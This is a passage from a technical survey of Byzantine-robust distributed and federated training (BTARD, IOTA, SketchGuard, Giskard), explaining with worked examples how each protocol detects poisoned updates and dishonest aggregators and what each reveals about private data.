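Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues (2022), in *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*, add defences against both bad contributions and bad aggregators, and call the result Byzantine-Tolerant All-Reduce (BTARD). The updates are gradients, which all nodes compute at the same parameters on data that they all hold.

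Each aggregator applies CenteredClip, a rule that Karimireddy, He and Jaggi had proposed for training with a server. It starts from some vector *v* and repeats

new *v* = *v* + (1/*n*) · Σᵢ clip(*g*ᵢ − *v*, *τ*),

where *g*ᵢ is node *i*'s copy of the chunk and clip shortens long differences to length *τ*, as in ClippedGossip. Unlike ClippedGossip, which clips once, CenteredClip keeps moving the centre until the clipped differences cancel out:

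Σᵢ clip(*g*ᵢ − *v*, *τ*) = 0.

Suppose the copies are the single numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1,000, and *τ* is 2. At *v* = 3, the clipped differences are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, which add up to zero, so the result is 3. The average of the four honest numbers is 2.5, and the plain average of all five is 202. A very large *τ* turns the rule into the plain average, and a *τ* close to zero turns it into the geometric median.

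Gorbunov and colleagues state that *b* Byzantine nodes can shift the centre by up to *τ* · *b*/*n*. This is right for one step from the honest average, but repeated steps can move the centre further. If the rule shortens no honest difference, the final shift can reach *τ* · *b*/(*n* − *b*), which is 0.5 in the example and 0.78*τ* with seven attackers among 16 nodes. The clipping limit also applies to each chunk separately, which lets attackers cause a larger shift than if the whole gradient were clipped. Clipping therefore only slows the damage, and BTARD relies on finding and removing the attackers.

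### Checking the aggregators

ButterflyClip is Butterfly All-Reduce with CenteredClip in place of the average. Before any node sends a chunk, every node publishes a hash of each of its chunks, which commits it to their content. The receiver checks each chunk against its hash. An aggregator also publishes a hash of its result before sending it, so it cannot send different results to different nodes.

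The other nodes still have to find out whether the result is correct. Collecting all the copies and repeating the calculation would cost each node *n* · *d* numbers, as much as a server receives. BTARD instead reduces every copy to one number. After the aggregators have published their hashes, the nodes jointly draw a random direction *z*. For each chunk, node *i* then publishes

*s*ᵢ = *z* · clip(*g*ᵢ − *v*, *τ*),

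the dot product of *z* and its own clipped difference from the result *v*. If *v* is correct, the clipped differences cancel out, so the numbers *s*ᵢ add up to zero as well. Anyone can check that sum.

Suppose three nodes contribute (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 2), with *τ* too large to have any effect. The correct result is (1, 1). With *z* = (0.6, 0.8), the nodes publish −0.8, −0.6 and 1.4, which add up to zero. If the aggregator had returned (1, 2), they would publish −1.6, −1.4 and 0.6, and the sum of −2.4 would reveal the error. An aggregator that knew *z* in advance could add an error perpendicular to it, such as (0.8, −0.6), without changing the sum. But the aggregator has to commit to its result before it learns *z*, so the probability that a false result passes is zero in exact arithmetic.

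Attackers must not be able to steer the draw. Each node publishes the hash of a random string, waits until all the others have done so, and reveals the string. The nodes then combine the strings bit by bit to get the random number. If a node withholds its string to avoid an unfavorable outcome, it loses its place and the others draw again.

A Byzantine contributor can still hide a Byzantine aggregator's error by publishing a false *s*ᵢ that brings the sum back to zero. An honest aggregator would detect the false value because it holds the contributor's chunk and can calculate the correct one, but when both are Byzantine, no honest node has that chunk. A majority vote limits the size of the error they can hide. Every node reports whether its own chunk lies farther than a set distance from the result, and if more than half report that it does, all nodes repeat the aggregation of that chunk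 together. Smaller errors go undetected until someone recomputes the contributor's gradient.

### Recomputing gradients and banning nodes

After each step, the same random draw selects *m* validators and *m* nodes for them to check. A public seed determines which training examples each node must use, so a validator can compute its assigned node's gradient and compare it with the published hashes. The validator does this instead of computing its own gradient for the next step.

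If the two disagree, the validator accuses the node, and all the others repeat the calculation. They ban the accused node if it was wrong, or the validator if the accusation was false, along with any node that covered up a false aggregation.

Some offences, such as withholding a chunk from one other node, leave no public evidence. The victim can then have the offender removed, but only by leaving too. Byzantine nodes gain nothing from abusing this rule. If one of seven attackers among 16 nodes uses it to remove an honest node, six attackers remain among 14 nodes, and their share falls from 44% to 43%.

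An attacker may escape detection because the validator is Byzantine or because another node is drawn for checking. With 16 nodes, seven of them attackers, and one validator per step, the chance that an honest validator checks an attacker is 7/16 · 9/15, or 26%. Repeating this calculation after each ban gives an average of about 37 steps to ban all seven, if they attack at every step.

Under Krum, Byzantine nodes can exploit the noise for as long as training lasts, whereas BTARD's bans limit each attacker to about *n*/*m* attempts on average, and its checks bound the damage from each attempt. This lets Gorbunov and colleagues prove that the attackers' contribution to the required number of steps grows as 1/*ε*², where *ε* is the target length of the gradient. The contribution from ordinary noise grows as 1/*ε*⁴, so when *ε* is small enough, Byzantine nodes barely lengthen the training.

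The protocol assumes that fewer than half of the nodes are Byzantine, but the proofs require that attackers make up at most a tenth of the nodes that are not validating, which allows one attacker among 16. If every node knows how many attackers are active at each step, the proofs use CenteredClip with a matching *τ*. If no node knows, they set *τ* to infinity, which reduces CenteredClip to plain averaging, and rely only on the vote and the bans.

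Each node transfers on the order of *d* + *n*² numbers per step. The chunks account for *d*, and the hashes, dot products and votes that all nodes broadcast account for *n*². With ten million parameters and 64 nodes, *n*² is only 4,096, which is negligible compared with *d*. With about 3,000 nodes, *n*² would be as large as *d*.

### Experiments with almost half the nodes malicious

Gorbunov and colleagues first trained ResNet-18, an image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10 with 16 nodes, seven of them Byzantine. The attackers behaved honestly for 1,000 steps and then attacked at every step until the others banned them, which usually took no more than 150 steps. They tried the following attacks:

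- sending the true gradient reversed and multiplied by 1,000;
- sending equally enlarged vectors in a common random direction;
- computing gradients on flipped labels;
- sending gradients that were 1,000 steps old;
- sending the honest average multiplied by −0.1 or −0.6, as in *Fall of Empires*;
- shifting every parameter slightly, as in *A Little Is Enough*.

With strong clipping (*τ* = 1, which shortened almost half of the honest vectors) and one validator per step, the model recovered from every attack except the one from *A Little Is Enough*. Guaranteeing recovery from that attack required two validators. Weak clipping (*τ* = 10) was less effective against the enlarged vectors. Without attackers, in a set-up that normally reaches 93.5% accuracy, BTARD's final accuracy was 0.6% below that of plain averaging when its clipping was strong and 0.1% above when it was weak.

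For comparison, the original CenteredClip, the geometric median and the coordinate-wise median ran on a trusted server that saw every gradient in full. They failed against most of the attacks, and the median did not converge even without an attack. The server versions had no validators to ban the seven attackers, so the attackers stayed for the whole run. Since CenteredClip failed on the server and succeeded within BTARD, the bans probably made most of the difference. The comparison therefore doesn't show that dividing the work makes a rule stronger.

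Attackers that struck only at every tenth step stayed longer, but they did less damage at any one time, and a single validator was enough with either level of clipping. The same was true with three attackers instead of seven.

A second experiment trained ALBERT-large, a language model, on text from Wikipedia. Seven of the 16 machines were again Byzantine, with one validator, and the attacks began at step 1,000 or 5,000. Some attacks raised the model's loss considerably, but the model recovered in much less time than training a new one to the same loss would have taken. Strong clipping sped up the recovery. Gorbunov and colleagues left the attacks from *Fall of Empires* and *A Little Is Enough* out of this experiment because the attackers would have needed an extra round of averaging at every step.

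With 64 machines, 31 of them Byzantine, and four validators, the honest nodes banned all 31 attackers within 100 to 150 steps. The loss returned to its original curve after about 150 steps. The test was run once for each of the two most effective attacks. On 16 machines, CenteredClip took less than 4% of the time for a step, even during an attack. Validation took more, up to an eighth of all computation when two of the 16 nodes were validating.

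Every attack in these experiments altered gradients, and none had a node return a false aggregate, so only the proof supports the random projection.

### Why the data must be public

BTARD avoids sending complete updates to any node in order to save bandwidth, not to keep the updates secret. Its security depends on any node being able to recompute any other node's gradient, which isn't possible in federated learning because nodes keep their training data private.

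The hashes still work when the data is private, and so does the random projection, since each node needs only its own chunks to calculate its numbers. Honest nodes can therefore still catch an aggregator that acts alone. But they can no longer settle an accusation about a contribution, or expose a contributor that covers for a Byzantine aggregator, because both require recomputing a gradient.

Requiring an accused node to hand over its data would defeat the purpose of federated learning, and it still would not prove the node honest. An attacker could relabel its images and compute the gradient correctly from the altered set, and anyone who repeated the calculation on that set would get the same hash. Recomputation proves that a gradient follows from certain data, so it catches poisoned data only when everyone already agrees on what the data should be. With a public data set, a mismatch would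 expose a backdoor that one node added to its own copy, but a backdoor in the shared data set itself would go undetected.

Gorbunov and colleagues cite a theorem by He, Karimireddy and Jaggi that limits how accurate any method can be when nodes have different data. Let *ζ*² be the bound on the average squared distance between an honest node's true gradient and the overall one, and *δ* the share of Byzantine nodes. For any method, there are cases in which the squared gradient at the end is at least of the order of *δ* · *ζ*², because attackers can shift their gradients by about *ζ* and look like honest nodes with unusual data. This limit applies even when a trusted server receives every update, so chunking does not cause it.

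*PoCQ* (2026), a defence for federated learning without a server, uses the hash of the previous block in a blockchain to assign several nodes to each validator, and nobody can influence who checks whom. A validator compares the length and direction of each update with those of the other updates it holds, including its own, and does not recompute anything. This takes a fraction of the time of a training step and needs nobody else's data. Like other such comparisons, it can mistake an honest node with unusual data for an attacker. The validators also see complete updates.

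### New identities

A banned attacker can return under a new name. Gorbunov and colleagues therefore suggest a probation period, as a heuristic without a full proof. A newcomer computes gradients that the others check but do not use. It becomes trusted after *T* successful checks and is expelled if it misses a single check.

Suppose an attacker has one graphics processor and divides its time between two identities, working for the first with probability *p*. The expected number of identities that become trusted is *p*ᵀ + (1 − *p*)ᵀ. For *T* = 10 and an even split, that is 0.002, compared with 1 for an attacker that supports a single identity honestly. The attacker's influence depends on its computing power rather than on how many identities it registers. This protection also needs public data for checking newcomers' work.

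### Pairs of aggregators in IOTA

Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)*, check aggregators by having two nodes perform the same aggregation. IOTA trains language models on a blockchain network that pays participants for their work. A model may be too large for one machine, so each node holds only some of its layers. Nodes with the same layers train separate copies and merge them at intervals. Each node's update consists of the new parameters of its copy.

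If *N* nodes hold the same layers, they form *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs. IOTA cuts the parameters into that many chunks and randomly assigns one to each pair. Both members of a pair download all *N* copies of their chunk, average them and upload the result. With 50 nodes, there are 1,225 chunks, and each node aggregates 49 of them, or 4% of the parameters, sharing exactly one with every other node. In total, each node transfers 4 + 2/*N* times the size of its parameters, about one full copy more than if each chunk had a single aggregator.

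When one member of a pair returns a false average, the two results differ. A single disagreement does not show which member is wrong, but a dishonest node disagrees with every honest partner, so the pattern across all pairs identifies it. Quinque and colleagues illustrate this with a matrix of agreements among 50 nodes, in which the ten deceptive nodes stand out clearly from the other 40.

Two dishonest partners can agree on the same false result. With ten attackers among 50 nodes, 45 of the 1,225 pairs are entirely dishonest, which puts 3.7% of the parameters at risk. Two attackers could find the chunk they share by comparing their lists of assignments, which weakens Quinque and colleagues' argument that nodes cannot collude because each knows only its own assignments.

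The second aggregator also helps when nodes fail. A chunk is lost only if both of its aggregators drop out, so with five failures among 50 nodes, more than 99% of the chunks survive. If 35% of the nodes fail, close to 90% do. (The paper's formula for the percentage of valid chunks, as printed, gives the percentage lost.)

Agreement between aggregators does not show that the contributions were honest. If three nodes upload 0.2, 0.4 and 30 for a parameter, two honest aggregators will both return the average, 10.2. Quinque and colleagues mention that the nodes could use an outlier-resistant rule instead of an average, but do not test one. To catch bad contributions, IOTA depends on validators who repeat part of a randomly chosen node's training and compare the node's layer outputs with their own. The node does not know when it is being checked. As in BTARD, this works only if the validator can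 obtain the same inputs.

The validators accept outputs that are close enough by cosine similarity. BTARD's hashes require an exact match, which fails if two machines round a number differently. A tolerance avoids this problem but lets an attacker make small changes.

| Check | False result from one aggregator | False result with an accomplice | Poisoned contribution | Possible with private data? |
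|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random projection (BTARD) | detects it | misses it if a contributor covers for the aggregator | misses it | yes |
| Agreement within a pair (IOTA) | detects it | misses it if both aggregators collude | misses it | yes |
| Recomputing a node's training | does not look for it | in BTARD, detects it if the accomplice comes up for a check | detects it | no |

For federated learning, a system could combine paired aggregators with a trimmed mean or median. Honest pairs would return the same values as a trustworthy server, and neither member would need a complete update or anyone's data. IOTA doesn't offer this privacy because its nodes upload all their parameters to shared storage. If nodes sent chunks directly instead, a Byzantine contributor could make two honest members of a pair disagree by sending them different versions. Requiring contributors to publish hashes first,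 as in BTARD, would prevent this.

### Use in large training runs

Splitting a model by layers exposes IOTA to an attack that no aggregation rule addresses. Each node passes its layers' outputs to the next group of nodes, and false outputs can spoil the training of everything that follows. *SENTINEL* (2026), which describes a different system from the filter that Donev tested, notes that Byzantine-robust methods in general protect the merging of copies of the same layers, not the signals between layers. Its system has nodes check those signals as they pass. Quinque and colleagues propose tracing high losses back to the nodes that processed the examples involved, but they tested this only in a toy simulation and left it out of the first release.

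Public reports on IOTA so far cover scale more than security. Cruz gives the developers' own account in *Orion-100B*. They opened the system to anyone in June 2025 with a planned model of 15 billion parameters, but the system collapsed almost immediately under overload and attacks. They then spent most of a year on smaller, controlled experiments.

In 2026, the developers trained a model of 100 billion parameters for about two days on 48 graphics processors in five American data centres. Each of sixteen groups of three nodes held a part of the model, and the nodes in each group merged their copies with Butterfly All-Reduce. Training phases lasted 100 minutes on average and merging phases 22 minutes. The developers rented all the machines themselves, and Cruz lists participation by untrusted nodes as future work. Three copies of each chunk would also be too few for Krum.

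No later test of the complete BTARD protocol under attack appears to have been published, so the 64-machine run from 2022 remains its largest.

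## Computing on complete updates that stay hidden

When each node aggregates one chunk of every update, as in Butterfly All-Reduce, it can judge only that chunk on its own. The nodes could still cooperate to apply a rule defined on whole updates. Krum, for example, needs only the distances between updates. The squared distance between two updates is the sum of the squared distances between their chunks, so each node can compute the part for its own chunk.

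### Exact Krum from partial distances

The following procedure gives the same result as Krum on a server. It is an illustration, not a published system.

1. Every node cuts its update at the same places and sends chunk *i* to holder *i*.
2. Each holder computes the squared distance between every two copies of its chunk and publishes the results.
3. Every node adds up the published distances for each pair of senders and runs Krum on the totals.
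4. Each holder sends out the winner's copy of its chunk.

In the earlier five-node example, the updates (*x*, *y*) were A = (0, 2), B = (1, 0), C = (1.9, 1.1), D = (3.2, 3.3) and E = (10, 1.2), where E came from the Byzantine node. Suppose one holder has all the *x* values and another has all the *y* values.

| Pair | Published by the *x* holder | Published by the *y* holder | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
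| A, B | 1.00 | 4.00 | 5.00 |
| A, C | 3.61 | 0.81 | 4.42 |
| A, D | 10.24 | 1.69 | 11.93 |
| A, E | 100.00 | 0.64 | 100.64 |
| B, C | 0.81 | 1.21 | 2.02 |
| B, D | 4.84 | 10.89 | 15.73 |
| B, E | 81.00 | 1.44 | 82.44 |
| C, D | 1.69 | 4.84 | 6.53 |
| C, E | 65.61 | 0.01 | 65.62 |
| D, E | 46.24 | 4.41 | 50.65 |

With *f* = 1, each node's score is the sum of its two smallest totals. C has the lowest score, 2.02 + 4.42 = 6.44, so the holders return C's update, (1.9, 1.1), as a server would. When each holder ran Krum on its own chunk, the result combined B's *x* with E's *y*.

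The same totals are enough for Multi-Krum and for Bulyan's first stage, and the holders can run Bulyan's second stage separately on each chunk. Dot products and squared lengths also add up over chunks, which is enough to compute cosine similarity and clip norms. This approach doesn't allow a loss test, because someone has to run a complete model.

With 16 nodes, each holder publishes only 120 distances. But the number of distances each node receives is about half the cube of the number of nodes, which comes to 500 million for 1,000 nodes. Large networks would have to add up the distances before they reach each node.

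### What the distances reveal, and what a false one does

The distances show which nodes have similar updates, and therefore probably similar data. They can also reveal parameters. Suppose two Byzantine nodes send (0, 0) and (1, 0), and C's squared distances to them are 4.82 and 2.02. The first distance minus the second equals 2*x* − 1, where *x* is C's first parameter, so 2*x* − 1 = 2.80 and *x* is 1.9.

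Because the holders publish separate distances for each chunk of a longer vector, the same trick reveals one parameter per chunk of every honest update in each round. The attackers can also probe a direction instead of a single parameter. For example, they can choose the gradient that a particular medical record would produce and measure how far each update points that way.

Krum's output leaks more, because it is one node's complete update and everyone learns whose it is. Multi-Krum and Bulyan average several updates, which exposes less of each. Every holder can also read its own chunk of every update.

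A Byzantine holder can do more harm here than when each holder aggregates its own chunk, because by reporting false distances it can control which node's update Krum selects for the whole model, rather than spoil only one chunk. Suppose the *y* holder reports a distance of 1,000 for every pair of honest nodes and 0 for every pair that includes E. E's score is then 46.24 + 65.61 = 111.85, while every honest score exceeds 1,000, so Krum selects E even though the *x* holder reported its distances correctly.

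Giving each chunk to three holders and taking the median of their three reports would protect against one false report per chunk. It would also triple the traffic to the holders and let three nodes read each chunk.

### Screening neighbours by sketch

A sender can instead summarise its own complete model, so that neighbours can estimate distances without any chunk holders. In *Screen Before You Fetch*, Rangwala, Azzedin and colleagues (2025) propose SketchGuard, which uses such summaries to save communication. With defences like BALANCE, a node must receive every neighbour's complete model, including those it then rejects. A node with 299 neighbours and a model of 60 million parameters therefore receives 72 gigabytes per round.

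SketchGuard's summary is a Count Sketch. It assigns each parameter at random to one of *k* buckets, gives it a random plus or minus sign, and adds up the signed values in each bucket. Suppose two models differ by (3, −1, 2, 0.5), the first and third parameters share one bucket, and the other two share a second. The squared sum in the first bucket is 25 or 1, depending on the signs, and averages 13. The squared sum in the second is 2.25 or 0.25 and averages 1.25. The two averages add up to 14.25, the exact squared distance between the models. With two buckets, the estimate from a single draw can be far off, but more buckets make it more accurate.

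If the nodes fix two models before the buckets and signs are drawn, the estimated squared distance between the models is within a factor of 1 ± *ε* of the true one with probability at least 1 − *δ*. The number of buckets required is on the order of 1/(*ε*²*δ*), regardless of how many parameters the models have. Rangwala and colleagues used 400 buckets for image models of about a million parameters. With *ε* = 0.15, the guarantee allows the estimate to fall outside that range for about one pair of models in five. The measured error had a standard deviation of 9.2%, somewhat more than the theoretical 7.1%.

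A filter only checks whether a distance is above or below its limit, so most errors in the estimated distance don't change the result. If the sketch is accurate to within 15%, the filter can misjudge only models whose true distance is between about 86% and 116% of the limit.

The order of the steps matters, because an attacker who knows the buckets and signs can hide any change. If the first parameter has a plus sign and the third has a minus sign in the same bucket, adding 1,000 to both leaves the sketch as it was. SketchGuard therefore works as follows:

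1. Each node trains, then commits to its new model by sending its neighbours a hash.
2. The nodes obtain a common random seed, which fixes the buckets and signs, and exchange sketches.
3. Each node requests complete models only from neighbours whose sketches are close enough to its own.
4. It checks each model against the hash and the sketch, and repeats the distance test on the complete model.
5. It averages the models that pass and permanently bans any neighbour whose model does not match its hash or sketch.

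Because of the exact test in step 4, a misleading sketch can waste a download but cannot make a node accept a model that BALANCE would reject. In one experiment, attackers placed their models 5% beyond the limit, and the sketch let through 17.6% of them. Without the exact test, the error rate was 68%, compared with 29% for both BALANCE and the full SketchGuard.

In the main comparison, with 50 nodes, 30% of them Byzantine, SketchGuard's error rate stayed within 0.3 percentage points of BALANCE's on three image data sets. It sent 70% as much data as BALANCE when BALANCE rejected the attackers' models. It did not reduce traffic under the attacks from *A Little Is Enough* and *Fall of Empires*, because BALANCE accepted those models. On simulated slow links, rounds took 74% as long as with BALANCE, or 61% when well-connected nodes also relayed models. With neither an attack nor relays, rounds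 took 21% longer than with BALANCE, because nodes had to wait for one another's hashes and sketches.

SketchGuard, like BALANCE, is vulnerable to attackers who stay just inside the distance limit. In Rangwala and colleagues' tests, a node accepted models whose distance from its own model was up to 2 times its own model's norm, a much looser limit than the 0.3 in the BALANCE tests described earlier. Attackers who stayed 5% inside that limit raised the error rate to 90% under BALANCE and 86% under SketchGuard. With an initial limit of 0.5, BALANCE's error rate under this attack was 34%.

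Every model accepted in SketchGuard arrives complete, so SketchGuard does not hide models. It cannot run unchanged in chunked gossip, because a node that receives one chunk cannot check a sketch of the whole model. Senders could instead publish a separate sketch for each chunk, using the same buckets and signs for all of them. These sketches would add up to a sketch of the complete model, and each receiver could check those for the chunks it gets. With ten chunks, the sketches would add 4,000 numbers to a million parameters. However, a receiver would not detect a false sketch of a chunk it did not receive, and no published test of this idea appears to exist.

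### Secret sharing and secure computation

Secret sharing hides values from the computers that process them. To share the number 7 among four holders, a node can choose a random line that passes through 7 at *x* = 0, such as 7 + 3*x*, and give each holder the line's height at one other point. The heights at *x* = 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 10, 13, 16 and 19. One holder alone learns nothing, because a line through its point can have any height at 0. Any two holders can draw the line and recover the 7. In practice, the numbers wrap around at a large prime, so each share looks random. If the node uses a curve of degree *t* instead of a line, recovering the number takes *t* + 1 shares.

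If the third holder falsely reports 20, the other three points are still on one line, so everyone can find and correct the false report. Holders can also add secrets without seeing them. If a second node shares the number 5 with the line 5 − *x*, each holder adds its two shares, and the sums lie on the line 12 + 2*x*, which has height 12 at 0.

Secure multi-party computation combines such steps into longer calculations, so that a group can compute an agreed function of private inputs and learn nothing but the result. Adding shares requires no communication, but multiplying two secrets requires the parties to exchange messages, and comparing or sorting secrets requires many multiplications.

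A share is as long as the whole update and reveals nothing about it, whereas a chunk holds only some of the update's parameters, say a sixteenth, in readable form. A node that shares a million parameters among 16 holders therefore sends 16 million numbers, but it would send only one million if it cut the update into 16 chunks and sent one to each holder.

Krum's distances need only additions and multiplications, but picking the nearest neighbours and the lowest score needs comparisons. Earlier server-based designs therefore computed the distances securely and then revealed them. *Secure Byzantine-Robust Machine Learning* (He, Karimireddy and Jaggi, 2020) divides the work between two servers that must not collude. *GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) describes BREA, another 2020 design, in which the server receives the whole distance matrix to complete Multi-Krum. If that server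 cooperated with two Byzantine nodes, they could probe honest updates just as in the five-node example.

SHARE, a later design, securely adds up updates within random groups of nodes, then applies a robust rule to the group averages. This reveals less about each node, but one Byzantine node can corrupt its group's average. If 10% of nodes are Byzantine, only about 35% of ten-node groups contain no Byzantine nodes.

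### Giskard: finding a median by counting

Touat and colleagues avoid both the server and the distances. Giskard computes a coordinate-wise median and finds it by counting. It arranges small committees of nodes in a tree, and all nodes also contribute their own updates at the bottom. For each parameter, it then repeats these steps:

1. The top committee announces a test value, at first the middle of the allowed range.
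2. Each node notes a 1 if its own parameter is at or below the test value and a 0 otherwise, and secret-shares this bit among the members of a committee at the base of the tree.
3. The committee checks that *b* · (1 − *b*) = 0 for each hidden bit *b*, which is true only of 0 and 1. It replaces invalid entries with 0 and adds up the bits.
4. The committees pass shares of their totals up the tree. The top committee adds random noise to the overall count and reveals the result.
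5. If the count is more than half the number of nodes, the search continues in the lower half of the range, and otherwise in the upper half.

The five values of *x* from the earlier example, 0, 1, 1.9, 3.2 and 10, show how the search works without noise. With a range from −16 to 16, the test values and counts are:

| Test value | Nodes at or below it | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 to 16 |
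| 8 | 4 | 0 to 8 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 to 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 to 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 to 2 |

Giskard returns the middle of the last range, 1.5, which is within half a unit of the true median, 1.9. Node E can lie in every round, but each lie changes the count by at most one. If E always answers 1, the last range is 0 to 1 and the result is 0.5, still close to the honest nodes' values.

Before noise is added, the result differs from the honest average by at most √*κ*₀ honest standard deviations plus half the width of the final range, where *κ*₀ = (*n* − *f*)/(⌈*n*/2⌉ − *f*). For 100 nodes, ten of them Byzantine, √*κ*₀ is 1.5.

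The protocol assumes that fewer than a quarter of all nodes are Byzantine, that the attacker chooses them before the protocol starts, that messages arrive within a known time, and that nodes have verified keys. Committees are chosen at random and are large enough that the chance of any having a quarter or more Byzantine members is below one in a trillion. If these assumptions hold, nodes see only the noisy counts and the median computed from them, and no committee can read an individual node's bits or update.

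Touat and colleagues estimate Giskard's communication by counting the numbers that nodes send in each step. With 10% of nodes Byzantine, the busiest node would transfer 392 gigabytes in a network of 1,000 nodes and 1.99 terabytes in a network of a million, about a fivefold increase. With a single committee, communication would rise 572-fold over the same range.

But these figures are for the median of a single number, found in ten counts. Transferring 392 gigabytes takes 52 minutes at one gigabit per second. The amount of data grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so for LeNet-5, which has about 60,000, the busiest node would have to transfer about 24 petabytes per training round. Giskard scales well with the number of nodes, but it requires far too much data transfer to be practical even for a small neural network.

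The accuracy tests ran the median on unencrypted updates from 100 nodes, 25 of them Byzantine, which is just over the protocol's limit. The attackers could see all honest updates, which the protocol would hide, so the attacks were stronger than real ones would be. The table gives the best accuracy reached during training, in per cent, for the median and for CAF. CAF is a robust rule that adjusts each update's weight using the updates' covariance, and it is too demanding for Giskard's committees to run.

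| Data | Median, *Fall of Empires* | CAF, *Fall of Empires* | Median, *A Little Is Enough* | CAF, *A Little Is Enough* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, nearly IID | 97 | 99 | 98 | 99 |
| MNIST, uneven | 96 | 99 | 98 | 99 |
| MNIST, very uneven | 18 | 97 | 84 | 98 |
| CIFAR-10, nearly IID | 57 | 70 | 48 | 70 |
| CIFAR-10, uneven | 21 | 59 | 31 | 67 |
| CIFAR-10, very uneven | 11 | 29 | 19 | 63 |

On MNIST, the median did well until the data became very uneven. On CIFAR-10, it lost much of its accuracy even with nearly IID data. The median itself causes these losses, so they would also occur if a server applied it to readable updates. The CIFAR-10 runs with CAF under the attack from *A Little Is Enough* ended early because training stalled.

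### How far privacy conflicts with robustness

Touat and colleagues call privacy and robustness "fundamentally in tension" because robust rules compare contributions that privacy mechanisms hide. Secure computation weakens this argument. In principle, a group holding secret shares of the updates can run any rule that a server can run on readable updates, including Krum. The obstacle is overhead, so Giskard uses a rule that can be replaced with a series of counts.

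Even when the inputs stay hidden, the result can reveal information about them. Differential privacy limits this leakage by adding noise, so that including or excluding one node's data changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^*ε*, apart from a small chance *δ* of failure. A smaller *ε* gives more privacy but requires more noise.

If each node adds noise to its own update, honest updates spread out, so Byzantine ones can deviate further without standing out. With noise of standard deviation *s* in each of *d* parameters, the average squared distance of an honest update from the true honest average grows by *d* · *s*². The error bounds for Krum and the median grow in proportion to this spread, so hiding updates this way weakens the robustness guarantees.

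Giskard adds noise to the counts instead, so the honest updates stay as close together as before. Touat and colleagues simulated this with 11,850 nodes, 24% of them Byzantine, on images of handwritten digits. Under the attack from *Fall of Empires*, with *ε* = 100, Giskard's method reached 63% accuracy, compared with 16% for CAF and 10% for the median when nodes added noise to their own updates. Giskard's method was the most accurate in 11 of 12 combinations of attack and privacy level. However, *ε* = 100 guarantees almost no privacy, because it allows probabilities to differ by a factor of e¹⁰⁰, and even *ε* = 10 allows a factor of about 22,000.

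Noise in the counts also reduces the tolerance for Byzantine nodes, since an error of 100 in a count has the same effect as 100 Byzantine nodes. By the formula in Giskard's privacy theorem, training 60,000 parameters for 100 rounds, with ten counts per median, *ε* = 10 and *δ* = 0.00001, requires noise with a standard deviation of about 4,400 in each count. That is less than half a per cent of the total in a network of a million nodes, but 44% in a network of 10,000, where the counts would be nearly useless. Privacy therefore conflicts with robustness much less in large networks, but generating the noise still accounts for about nine tenths of the busiest node's traffic in the estimate for a million nodes.

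Some defences need information that secure aggregation does not supply. BTARD's checks on contributions, for instance, need public data. A node can't track each neighbour's past behaviour unless it knows which contributions came from the same neighbour, and systems such as UnlinkableDFL deliberately conceal this.

### Recognising the sender of an anonymous chunk

Hiding a chunk's sender on the network does not stop the chunk's contents from revealing who sent it. In UnlinkableDFL, the nodes that relay a chunk shuffle it with up to 99 other packets and delay it at random. They also send dummy packets to hide when a node has trained. Feng and colleagues report that, with all these measures, an attacker who watched the traffic identified senders no better than by guessing.

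The privacy guarantee does not cover what the recipient reads after decrypting a chunk. In a separate test, a curious recipient tried to link chunks using the fingerprints that remain in their contents. The attack was less effective when nodes sent only some of their chunks and when the data were closer to IID.

A node's data leave such fingerprints because they push its parameters in similar directions round after round. The earlier calculation of how visible an attack is in one chunk can also be used to estimate how visible these fingerprints are. Suppose that, in a chunk of 10,000 parameters, one node's values consistently differ from another's by 0.4 times the random noise in each parameter. The squared distance between the two nodes' chunks is then 5.7 standard deviations larger than the squared distance between two chunks from the same node. A recipient could therefore recognise a node's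 chunk from one round to the next, although no single parameter would identify the node. Matching different parts of the same model is harder because they have no parameters in common.

Cutting a model into chunks and leaving off the sender's name therefore provides less privacy than it seems to, especially when nodes have very different data. Shatter's small random chunks reduce this risk, but recipients can still read the chunks' contents, which they cannot do with secret shares.

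A defender cannot reliably use the same fingerprints to group chunks by sender and restore the evidence that anonymity removes. A Byzantine node can choose its parameters freely, so it can give each chunk a different fingerprint or imitate an honest node's. The fingerprints are most reliable for honest nodes, the ones anonymity is supposed to protect.
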